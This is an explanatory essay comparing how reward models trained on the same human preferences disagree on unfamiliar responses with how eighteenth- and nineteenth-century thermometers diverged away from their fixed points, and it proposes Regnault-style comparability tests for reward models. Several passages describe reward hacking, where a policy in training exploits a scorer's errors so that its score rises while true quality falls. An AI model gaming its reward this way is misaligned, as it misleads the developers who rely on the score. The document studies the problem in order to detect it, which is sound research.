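# Disagreement among reward models off-distribution, compared with thermometers that diverge

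## Why thermometers and reward models agree where they were calibrated and differ elsewhere

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of a response, usually a chatbot's answer to a request. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of human judges because a language model produces too many responses during training for people to read them all. Reward models trained on the same judgements tend to perform alike on responses like those people judged, but their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. A developer with several such models has to decide what the difference means.

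Thermometer makers faced a similar problem in the eighteenth century. Their instruments agreed at the temperatures used for calibration but disagreed at others, and there was no better instrument to check them against. Physicists eventually solved the problem, and historians have described their methods in detail. Each method needs to be checked separately to see whether it applies to reward models.

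### Calibrating a liquid thermometer

A liquid thermometer is a bulb of liquid with a narrow tube above it. When the liquid warms, it expands and climbs the tube. To convert the liquid's height into a temperature, the maker needs fixed points, which NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) define as phenomena known to always occur at the same temperature. Early candidates included the first night frost and the congealing of aniseed oil.

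Melting ice and boiling water lasted longer as fixed points, though boiling water was hard to standardize. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that in 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Steam at a stated pressure proved a more reliable standard than the water itself.

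The rest of the recipe is short. As Rudnyi (2025), in *The Problem of Coordination*, describes it, the maker marks the liquid's level at the freezing point of water and again at the boiling point, then divides the distance between the marks into equal intervals. If V₀ and V₁₀₀ are the liquid's volumes at the two points, a thermometer whose liquid has volume V reads

t = 100 × (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀)

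(Strictly, V is the volume as it appears against the glass, which expands too.) The formula gives 0 and 100 at the fixed points for any liquid whatever. Between them the reading depends on how that liquid happens to expand, and two liquids give the same readings only if equal steps in the volume of one always go with equal steps in the volume of the other. Common liquids fail this condition badly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes reproduce Chang's figures for three thermometers placed in the same surroundings:

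| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers work, and their makers calibrated them correctly. But in a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

Finding out which reading is right requires knowing which liquid expands evenly with temperature, but the inquiry is circular. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" meaning "to do with laws"). Nobody can observe temperature, X, directly, so people infer it from the volume of a liquid, Y, using a law X = f(Y). But testing a proposed f requires values of both X and Y, and they have no values of X. Rudnyi shows that mercury's rate of expansion varies with temperature when alcohol is the standard, and that alcohol's varies when mercury is the standard.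 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands more uniformly until people choose a standard liquid.

De Luc tried to test thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to settle halfway between the two, at 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he declared mercury nature's gift to thermometry. But the halfway rule holds only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. René-Just Haüy's treatise of 1803 implied that the true temperatures of such mixtures were lower than De Luc's calculated values, while John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were higher, so choosing between thermometers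 now depended on a dispute about the nature of heat. Lord Kelvin's absolute scale, which depends on no particular substance, came decades later.

### Training and using a reward model

The raw material for a reward model is a set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers then take a pretrained language model, alter it so that its output is a single number, and adjust it until the numbers fit the recorded choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use it in this form:

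P(y₂ preferred to y₁, given x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, each response has a probability of one half of being chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 2 higher has about 0.88. Training fits r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does not change the fit.

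Developers use the finished score in two main ways to steer a policy, the model that produces the responses. In best-of-n selection they draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning they change the policy itself so that its average score rises, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

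where π is the new policy, π₀ the old one, λ the strength of the penalty, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a paper from the company FuturixAI, says that Bradley–Terry models remain the default kind of learned score. Some leading developers have moved to other kinds. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced the single-number reward model with one that writes an assessment guided by a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and Kimi K3's developers use a judge that ranks candidates in a tournament. These judgments are still proxies, measured in place of the quantity the developers want.

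### Underspecification and the move off-distribution

An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Underspecification can explain why two models that do equally well on familiar inputs differ on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit. The choice of model can then depend on something arbitrary, even the random seed that sets a network's starting values.

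Underspecification differs from a fault in which relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A second model trained the same way should rely on the marks too, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. Comparison can reveal underspecification because underspecified models trained the same way differ from one another off-distribution.

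Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar data can still disagree about which responses are best. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, these models had nearly the same accuracy. The largest ones, judging summaries of Reddit posts, matched the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation across models of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both the summarisation task and a dialogue task. Some of those disagreements may be near-ties, and two models picking at random would disagree 15 times in 16. The average scores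 are stronger evidence of divergence, because models from other pretraining runs rated a given model's favourite responses significantly lower than that model did.

Choosing responses by their reward-model scores makes the problem worse, because it favours responses that the model overrates. If a score is true quality plus some error, the highest-scoring response is likely to have a large error in its favour, and that error tends to grow as a developer searches more responses. Selection also changes the distribution of responses. By a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues cite, best-of-n selection shifts it by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Reinforcement learning can shift it much further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical standpoint, points out that the optimised policy may favour outputs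 that were rare in the preference data or absent from it, so a good fit to those data guarantees little about how well the model scores those outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss the reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on the responses people compared and on the optimised policy's responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled responses every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the summarisation task and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most where the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak. *Rubric Dropout*, a paper from August 2026, gives a recent example of the harm that can result, with rubric-based scores in place of a Bradley–Terry model. A policy trained on medical prompts at first improved on both its training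 score and a separate "gold" score on unfamiliar questions. Around step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training score kept rising to 72%. Gaining a high score by exploiting the scorer's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

### How closely the two cases correspond

| | Thermometer | Reward model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working substance | Mercury, alcohol, water | The pretrained network, down to its random seed | Fair |
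| Fixed point | Melting ice, steam | Pairs of responses that people have compared | Doubtful |
| Range | 0 to 100 °C | Prompts and responses like those in the training data | Doubtful |
| Reading | Degrees | The score | Partial: comparable only within one prompt |
| Failure | Mercury freezes or boils | A bad response gets a high score | Doubtful |

The fixed-point row is the weakest part of the comparison. Every thermometer reads exactly 0 in melting ice because its maker put the mark there. A reward model gets many familiar comparisons wrong, and two models that each match people 71.4% of the time could in principle disagree with each other on as many as 57% of pairs. Comparisons also do not set the absolute level of the scores. Developers can convert scores into probabilities afterwards, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a conversion fitted across all prompts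 may fail on a particular kind of prompt. A thermometer's steam point does not move with use, but the paper says the conversion goes out of date as the policy changes.

Temperatures lie along a single line, so a bath is either between a thermometer's two fixed points or beyond one of them. Responses differ in length, subject, style, accuracy and much else, and there is no agreed measure of how far one lies from a reward model's training data. Chang's three liquids also disagree between their fixed points, whereas reward models cause trouble mainly on responses unlike their training data. A closer parallel is a thermometer used outside its fixed points, in a Siberian winter or a furnace.

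The comparison in the failure row is doubtful for a different reason. Mercury boils at 357 °C regardless of who reads the thermometer, but a policy in training changes in whatever direction raises its score, and exploiting the reward model's errors is among the easiest ways to raise it.

The circularity applies only partly to reward models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates an instrument's indication, such as a mark on a scale, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the thing measured. A reward model's score of 3.1 is an indication, and getting from it to the outcome "this is a good answer" takes assumptions about how scores relate to quality. People can often check that outcome by reading the new response and judging it themselves, whereas no one could reliably tell 44 degrees from 50 by touch. The circularity returns when a response is too long or too technical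 for people to judge well.

No known source makes this whole comparison, and the matches in the table rest on argument alone, but several sources come close. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites the diverging thermometers as a lesson for AI evaluation, without applying it to reward models. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation has little basis in metrology, the science of measurement. An online essay, *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, asks what a thermometer for the inside of a neural network would be like. The closest is another essay, *Alignment as a measurement problem*, which argues that training on human feedback relies on a proxy bound to diverge from what people value once the context shifts far enough. But it contrasts this with temperature, for which it says the choice of thermometer does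 not matter. That is true of good modern thermometers within their working ranges, but it was not true of De Luc's.

When reward models disagree about which of two responses is better, at least one must be wrong, assuming there is a right order, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is harder to interpret. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a forum post by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats agreement between differently built instruments as a sign that they track one real property. A footnote, which the author credits to the language model Claude Opus 4.5, adds that they might be tracking separate properties that are correlated in the range observed so far. This is a particular concern for reward models that share data and architecture. Researchers comparing thermometers had the same two problems. The French experimentalist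 Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when their construction varied, which he could do without knowing the true temperature.

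## Putting instruments on a common scale and testing whether they are comparable

Regnault could not compare his air thermometers by their raw readings, which were pressures. In melting ice, one read 762.75 mm of mercury and another, which held thinner air, read 583.07 mm. So he converted each pressure into a temperature with the formula used for liquid thermometers, putting that instrument's own pressures in place of volumes. After the conversion, a difference between two thermometers showed a disagreement about temperature. Reward models need a conversion too, because two of them can rank responses in the same order, by the same margins, and still give very different scores.

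### Removing the free constant

Because the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on score differences, any model r that fits the recorded choices has equally good rivals of the form

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C is any function of the prompt x. Nothing in the training data determines C(x), so two models can have different values of it on every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum or the median of several models' scores meaningless.

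For example, two reward models might score responses a and b to the same prompt, and a cautious developer might rank each response by the lower of its two scores.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, raw | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2, raw | −3 | −2 |
| Minimum, raw | −3 | −2 |
| Model 1, centred | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 2, centred | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum, centred | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose model 1 scores response a one point higher than response b to the same prompt, and model 2 scores b one point higher than a, so the two responses should tie. Taking the minimum of the models' raw scores for each response selects b, because both minima come from model 2. Adding 10 to all of model 2's scores wouldn't change the difference between them, but both minima would then come from model 1 and a would win. Centring the scores first, by subtracting each model's average over the responses to that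 prompt, gives the tie.

Raw scores also distort how much the models disagree. The two models' raw scores are 5 apart on a and 3 apart on b, but after centring they are 1 apart on both. The plain average of several models' scores is safer than the minimum, because the constants add the same amount to every response's average and so don't change the ranking.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constant during training. In place of the Bradley–Terry loss alone, they minimise

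loss + η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²], with η = 0.01

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The extra term pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero. A model can satisfy it by adjusting C(x), which costs nothing in fit, so a pair scored 2 and 1 drifts towards 0.5 and −0.5. This settles the constant on prompts like those in the training data. On an unfamiliar prompt the network has to extrapolate C(x) along with everything else, and two models may extrapolate it differently.

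Centring after training avoids that difficulty, since it works on any prompt for which all the models score the same set of responses. But a centred score only places a response relative to the others in its set, so the scores of five terrible answers average zero, as do those of five excellent ones.

A z-score also divides the centred score by the standard deviation of the model's scores. That helps when models use different units, but Bradley–Terry models already share a unit, because a given gap between scores always corresponds to the same probability of preference. Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about the size of the gap. With two responses in the set, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3 give identical z-scores. Z-scores computed over a whole dataset subtract one constant per model, so they fail to remove the differences between prompts.

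Rank correlation depends only on the order in which each model ranks the responses, so no choice of C(x) can affect it. Its weakness is that a swap between two nearly equal responses counts as much as a swap between a good response and a bad one.

Some models have no free constant. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their factuality models on labels for single examples, which fix the level of the scores, so they could combine those models without adjustment. But models given the same rating scale may still use it differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, had three language models rate the aesthetic value of texts from 1 to 100. For texts from policies built on Mistral-7B, the average rating was about 29 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 33 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46 from DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had trained separate policies against each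 judge, so the texts were not identical. But policies built on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave similar averages of 28, 32 and 46, so most of the gap probably comes from how each judge uses the scale, and ratings like these need centring as well.

### Regnault's test of 1847

Once the readings were on one scale, Regnault could test whether the thermometers were comparable. In Chang's account, quoted in NYU's lecture notes, a type of thermometer can be accurate only if all thermometers of that type agree. Regnault varied a feature of the thermometers' construction that should not matter, calibrated every instrument at the same two fixed points, and compared their readings at higher temperatures.

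For mercury thermometers he varied the glass. The notes reproduce his results in °C, with an air thermometer as the reference:

| Air thermometer | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
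| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

The thermometers all contained mercury, but each type of glass expanded differently as it warmed. According to the handbook *High Temperatures*, mercury thermometers never differed by more than 0.3 °C between the fixed points of melting ice and steam, so someone who tested them only in that range would have thought them nearly interchangeable. At higher temperatures, the difference between crystal and ordinary glass thermometers grew from 0.6 °C at 150 °C to 6.5 °C at 350 °C.

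Regnault compared air thermometers containing air at different densities. Two thermometers with pressures of 762.75 and 583.07 mm in melting ice agreed to within 0.04 °C near 212 and 239 °C, but differed by 0.29 °C near 340 °C. In another run, with starting pressures of 751 and 1,486 mm, the readings differed by 0.13 °C near 324 °C.

Regnault also changed the gas. A sulphur dioxide thermometer matched the air thermometer near 98 °C, but read almost three degrees lower, 317.73 °C, when the air thermometer read 320.68 °C. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers stayed within about 0.2 °C of the air thermometer, which he took to be the limit of his experimental error. The lecture notes label the sulphur dioxide "sulfuric acid", which must be a slip, because sulphuric acid is not a gas at either fixed point. *High Temperatures* calls it sulphurous acid, an old name for sulphur dioxide.

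Whether a type of thermometer passes the test depends on how broadly the type is defined. Because of the sulphur dioxide result, gas thermometers as a whole fail, although air thermometers pass. Regnault chose the narrower type and said that above 100 °C he would use only air thermometers. A developer faces the same choice between testing all reward models trained on a given set of preferences and testing only those that also share a particular size and architecture.

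Whether thermometers pass a comparability test also depends on how precisely the experimenter can measure. Later in the century Pierre Chappuis compared gas thermometers much more precisely at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). He found that hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differed systematically even between the fixed points. At 50 °C nitrogen and hydrogen differed by 0.009 °C, and nitrogen and carbon dioxide by 0.059 °C, both too small for Regnault's apparatus to detect.

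Regnault had to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes leading to the bulb, and he used mercury thermometers, the type his own results discredited. Chang defends this on several grounds. The tubes held little air, so an error there barely changed the result, and mercury thermometers were reliable at the tubes' modest temperatures. The test also depended only on whether the final readings agreed.

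### What a pass establishes

A failure puts a lower limit on a type's error, and nobody needs the true temperature to work it out. If two thermometers in one bath read a and b, and the true temperature is T, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − T| + |b − T|

so at least one of them is wrong by half the gap or more. At 350 °C on the air thermometer, the crystal or the ordinary-glass thermometer was wrong by at least 3.25 °C, whatever the true temperature was. Agreement is therefore necessary for a type to be accurate.

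Agreement between instruments is not sufficient to show that they are accurate, because they can agree on a wrong value. Several identical water thermometers would all read 26 in a bath where a mercury thermometer reads 50, and their agreement would not be evidence for 26. Granados Mateo likewise notes that Regnault showed the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. Regnault could always have varied another feature of the construction, so deciding when to stop testing was a matter of trained judgement. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, the evidence for accuracy came from separate experiments by James Joule and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), which established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the thermodynamic scale.

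Regnault's test is attractive because it assumes so little. De Luc's mixing experiments needed a theory of heat, while Regnault needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang also describes two ways such a minimal test can be inconclusive. Several types of thermometer might pass but disagree with one another, or no type might pass.

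The principle of single value is less secure for the quality of a response than for temperature. Two people can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken, so its quality may have no single value. The test still works if it is applied to a narrower quantity. Reward models trained on the same set of annotators' comparisons all estimate the probability that people like those annotators would choose one response over another. That probability has one value even when the annotators are divided, so two models that give it different values cannot both be right.

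### Non-uniqueness in the present temperature scale

Thermometrists still run Regnault's test, more precisely than he could. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90) uses the electrical resistance of platinum thermometers to define temperatures from about −259 °C to 962 °C. A laboratory measures a thermometer's resistance at several fixed points, such as the freezing points of tin and zinc, and divides each value by the resistance at the triple point of water, where ice, water and vapour coexist. It then compares these ratios with a published reference curve and fits a simple equation to the deviations. The curve and the equation together give the temperatures between the fixed points.

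Two correctly calibrated thermometers can still disagree between the fixed points, because no simple equation captures every difference between two pieces of wire. BIPM's *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* calls the result non-uniqueness and gives the general form of the error in a resistance ratio W:

δW = (W − W₁)(W − W₂) … (W − W_N) · g(W)

W₁ to W_N are the ratios at the fixed points. At each fixed point one of the brackets is zero, so the error vanishes there, but it can grow in between. The function g depends on the thermometer, and the guide attributes it to crystal structure, impurities and other irregularities in the platinum.

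Type 1 non-uniqueness means that a single thermometer can give two different temperatures for the same resistance. This happens because ITS-90 divides its range into overlapping parts, each with its own equation and fixed points. The two largest studies the guide cites, from 2002 and 2009, tested 65 and 50 thermometers. Near 93 °C, where the effect peaks, the differences had standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.48 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree). The guide suggests that the 2009 figure is higher because that sample covered more makers and models.

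Type 3 non-uniqueness is disagreement between thermometers of the same kind that use the same equation and fixed points, which makes it the modern counterpart of what Regnault studied when he compared glasses. Type 2 concerns different kinds of instrument and matters only below about −249 °C. *Investigations of Type 3 non-uniqueness in standard platinum resistance thermometers* (Veltcheva, Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of Type 3 at national laboratories in Britain, Spain and Poland. Each laboratory compared six to eight thermometers from various manufacturers, including two that travelled to all three. The researchers measured each thermometer's resistance as a ratio to that of a reference thermometer in the same bath, so small drifts in the bath's temperature cancelled out. They then plotted each thermometer relative to the average of its group, which is a form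 of centring.

Type 3 non-uniqueness was at most ±0.1 mK from −95 °C to 30 °C and rose to ±0.2 mK at 80 °C. These figures are upper limits because they include measurement error. They exclude a 12 mK discrepancy in one cryostat, which probably came from uneven temperatures inside it. When the researchers dropped the mercury point (−39 °C) from one version of the calibration and used a point at 30 °C instead, the spread at −95 °C grew from ±0.15 to ±0.3 mK.

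Thermometers agree this closely partly because ITS-90 excludes unsuitable ones before anyone compares them. At the melting point of gallium, 29.76 °C, a thermometer's resistance must be at least 1.11807 times its resistance at the triple point of water. Only very pure, unstrained platinum meets this requirement, and wires that meet it behave alike over the rest of the range. One measurement near room temperature is therefore a good guide to behaviour hundreds of degrees away. An equivalent test would be very useful for reward models, but accuracy on familiar data does not provide one.

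### Twenty-five reward models

The closest counterpart to Regnault's experiment is the one by Eisenstein and colleagues, which crossed five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed is like the glass: it shapes the instrument before calibration, and nobody intends it to matter. It set each network's starting values and the sample of web text it learned from. The fine-tuning seed changes only how the calibration is carried out on a given network. The researchers repeated the design at three sizes of the language model T5 and on three tasks. Accuracy on familiar data, in per cent with the standard deviation over 25 models, varied little:

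| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The researchers then used each model to pick the best of n summaries and scored its picks with the other models. The next table covers the largest models. A model's "gain" is how much higher it scores its top summary than an average one. The last two columns show how much of that gain remains, as a share, when other models score the same summaries, calculated here from the published averages.

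| n | Same favourite, different pretraining | Same favourite, shared pretraining | Gain remaining, different pretraining | Gain remaining, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 76% | 90% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 76% | 89% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 76% | 89% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 76% | 89% |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more on every measure. A developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would have seen about 11% of the gain disappear, less than half the true sensitivity to arbitrary choices. An earlier experiment has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, but both started from networks with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suggest the comparison may have understated the problem.

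The share of models with the same favourite falls steeply as n rises, partly because a larger set contains more near-ties. The gain columns, which avoid this problem, hardly change. In the other combinations of size and task with published averages, the share of the gain remaining under different pretraining also fell by less than four percentage points between the smallest n and the largest. A constant share would be expected if the models' scores had a fixed correlation. For two normally distributed scores with equal spread and correlation ρ, picking the highest of n on one score raises the other by ρ times as much, whatever n is. So best-of-n selection, at least up to 64 responses, mostly exposes disagreement that was already present in the policy's ordinary responses, with little sign that the models diverge further as n rises.

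The evidence for growing divergence comes from reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further. Agreement between reward models fell over the 20,000 steps of training, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation over five summaries per prompt. But a policy that has trained for a long time under a weak penalty may produce five very similar summaries, which reward models will order almost at random. Scoring a fixed, varied set of responses alongside the policy's own would show how much of the fall comes from this similarity.

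Larger models were no more comparable than smaller ones. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same favourite of 64 summaries 30% of the time at the smallest size and 26% at the largest. For models that shared pretraining, agreement fell from 59% at the smallest size to 43% at the largest, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more as the models grew. These models are very small by present standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

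The experiment also has the same limit as Regnault's. All the models in an ensemble can reward the same fault, such as needless length, and comparing them will not reveal it.

### Ten heads on one network, and a 2026 check

Banerjee and colleagues describe ten independently trained, identically configured reward models that give widely varying scores to the same response. The appendix to their paper shows that the ten are less independent than this suggests, because they share one network, like a thermometer with one tube of mercury and ten scales. The researchers trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and froze the network. They then added ten reward heads, each a list of 2,048 weights that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score, and trained only those heads, 20,480 weights in all.

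The heads still disagreed. The researchers calculated the variance of the ten scores for each preferred response in four sets of test prompts. It averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variance could come from the free constant, so they also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which the constant cannot affect. That variance was also substantial, and they conclude that the heads had learned different preferences.

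The measurement alone doesn't support that conclusion. If one head's scores were exactly double another's, their score differences would vary between the heads, but both heads would rank every pair of responses the same way. To show that preferences differ, one has to count how often the two heads prefer different responses.

The source of the variance is also in doubt. Fitting a single head to a frozen network is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with tens of thousands of comparisons for 2,048 weights there should be close to one best solution. Ten heads trained for long enough should converge on it. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so much of their disagreement may come from their random starting weights. Longer training would shrink that disagreement, but not disagreement caused by underspecification.

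*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data efficiently, reports a narrower check on more recent models. Five versions of a reward model, trained with different random seeds, were tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Their scores varied by about 0.011 overall, but by 0.072 in a part of the benchmark that depends on subtle differences between responses. This fits the pattern of stable averages hiding unstable details. But the scores measure how often a model is right, and two models with the same score can make different mistakes. The check also did not vary pretraining. It did include five training runs with the same seed, a sensible control that Eisenstein and colleagues do not report, to measure the variation that remains when nothing is deliberately changed.

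### Running the test on a type of reward model

A developer can combine these methods into one procedure, though no source describes it in this form. The developer first states what defines the type, such as its size, architecture, preference data and training method, and everything else can vary. Repeating one training run with the same seed shows how much noise the hardware and software add. The developer then varies the fine-tuning seed, the order of the data and which random half of the comparisons is used for training. The pretraining seed matters most on the evidence so far, but it is by far the most expensive to vary. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained networks, so anyone can practise on small models. With large models, a developer may have to use base models from different companies instead, which changes much more than the seed and so tests a broader type.

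All the models then score the same responses. For two responses to one prompt, let d_ij be the score difference from the model with pretraining seed i and fine-tuning seed j. Taking differences removes the free constant. With J fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed, the developer can estimate the part of the variance that comes from pretraining:

σ²_pre = Var_i(d̄_i) − (1/J) · mean_i[Var_j(d_ij)]

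Here d̄_i is the average difference for pretraining seed i. The second term removes the variation that fine-tuning seeds contribute to those averages. With only five pretraining seeds, the estimate for a single pair of responses is rough, so the developer should average it over many pairs. The developer should also record how often two models prefer different responses, since a difference in scale alone can inflate the variance.

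The next step is to plot this spread against distance from the training data, which gives the equivalent of Regnault's table. Thermometrists have temperature for the horizontal axis, but a developer has to use a substitute, and each one has a fault. The KL divergence from the starting policy is easy to calculate, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that the preference data usually come from some other policy, so a response can be close to the starting policy and far from anything people judged. Another option is to turn every response into a list of numbers with a separate language model and measure the distance to the nearest training example, but that model's measure of similarity may also be wrong off-distribution. This option can be defended in the same way as Regnault's use of mercury thermometers, because the model only sorts responses into near and far, and the result still depends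 on whether the final scores agree. Using both measures would show whether the result depends on which one is chosen.

Non-uniqueness among thermometers is zero at a fixed point, but reward models already disagree on familiar responses, so the plot should show how far their spread rises above that baseline. The average spread can also hide a small group of responses on which the models disagree strongly. The plot should show those responses as a separate curve, because a policy trained on one model's scores may learn to produce them.

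To disqualify a type of reward model, the developer needs a tolerance, chosen before seeing the results. Suppose errors of one point or more are unacceptable. If two models put the difference between a pair of responses at +1.5 and −0.5, they are two points apart, so at least one of them is wrong by a point or more. If gaps of that size are common at some distance from the training distribution, the type fails, but only at that distance and beyond. Regnault gave up mercury thermometers above 100 °C, but they still worked well at the temperature of a warm bath. A type of reward model could likewise be fit for choosing among 16 responses but unfit for 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

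Wide disagreement under the same seed is a more basic failure, because it means training is not repeatable even when nothing has changed. High accuracy on familiar comparisons should not be enough to accept a type that fails either test, since all 25 of Eisenstein and colleagues' models would have passed on accuracy.

A pass is less trustworthy than a failure, because 25 models that differ only in their random seeds may all learn the same feature of good responses when another feature would have fitted the training data equally well. To check for this, a developer has to train models that differ on purpose.

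## Training rival models that fit the same data and differ on new inputs

If a new random seed is like a new kind of glass, then making a model rely on a different feature, such as a response's length instead of its accuracy, is like using a new liquid. De Luc could simply fill one tube with mercury and another with alcohol, but a developer who suspects that a network could have used a different feature has to train a model that uses it, often without knowing what the feature is.

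### Features that always coincide in training

Suppose every training photograph of a waterbird has water behind it, and every photograph of a landbird has land behind it. A model can learn to recognise either the bird or the background and still label every training photograph correctly. This is a complete spurious correlation, meaning that the wanted feature and an unwanted one coincide on every training example. Given a photograph of a duck on a lawn, a model that learned the bird would answer "waterbird" and one that learned the background would answer "landbird", and the training labels give no reason to prefer either answer. A reward model would face the same problem if the more accurate response in every training comparison were also the longer one.

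Ordinary ensembles are bad at producing models that differ on new inputs, because networks tend to learn the simpler feature and changing the random seed seldom changes which feature they learn. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour always matched the digit. When they coloured the digits at random, accuracy was 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

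Lee, Yao and Finn (*Diversify and Disambiguate*, 2022) built the bird example into a benchmark, Waterbirds-CC, by removing the exceptions from an existing set of pictures. They measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### DivDis: independent answers, then a few labels

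Lee, Yao and Finn's own method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, called heads, and trains each head to fit the labelled data. It also uses a set of new inputs without labels, here called the target data, and makes the heads' answers on them statistically independent. The training loss is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled data. The middle term sums MI over pairs of heads. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, or how much one head's answer helps predict the other's, and it is zero when the answers are independent. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every new input the same answer.

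Each training step takes a batch of labelled inputs and a batch of target inputs, computes the three terms, and adjusts both the heads and the network beneath them. Because the network can change, the heads aren't limited to a fixed set of features, unlike the ten reward heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen network. Lee and colleagues train the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses all of another head's answers still relies on the same feature.

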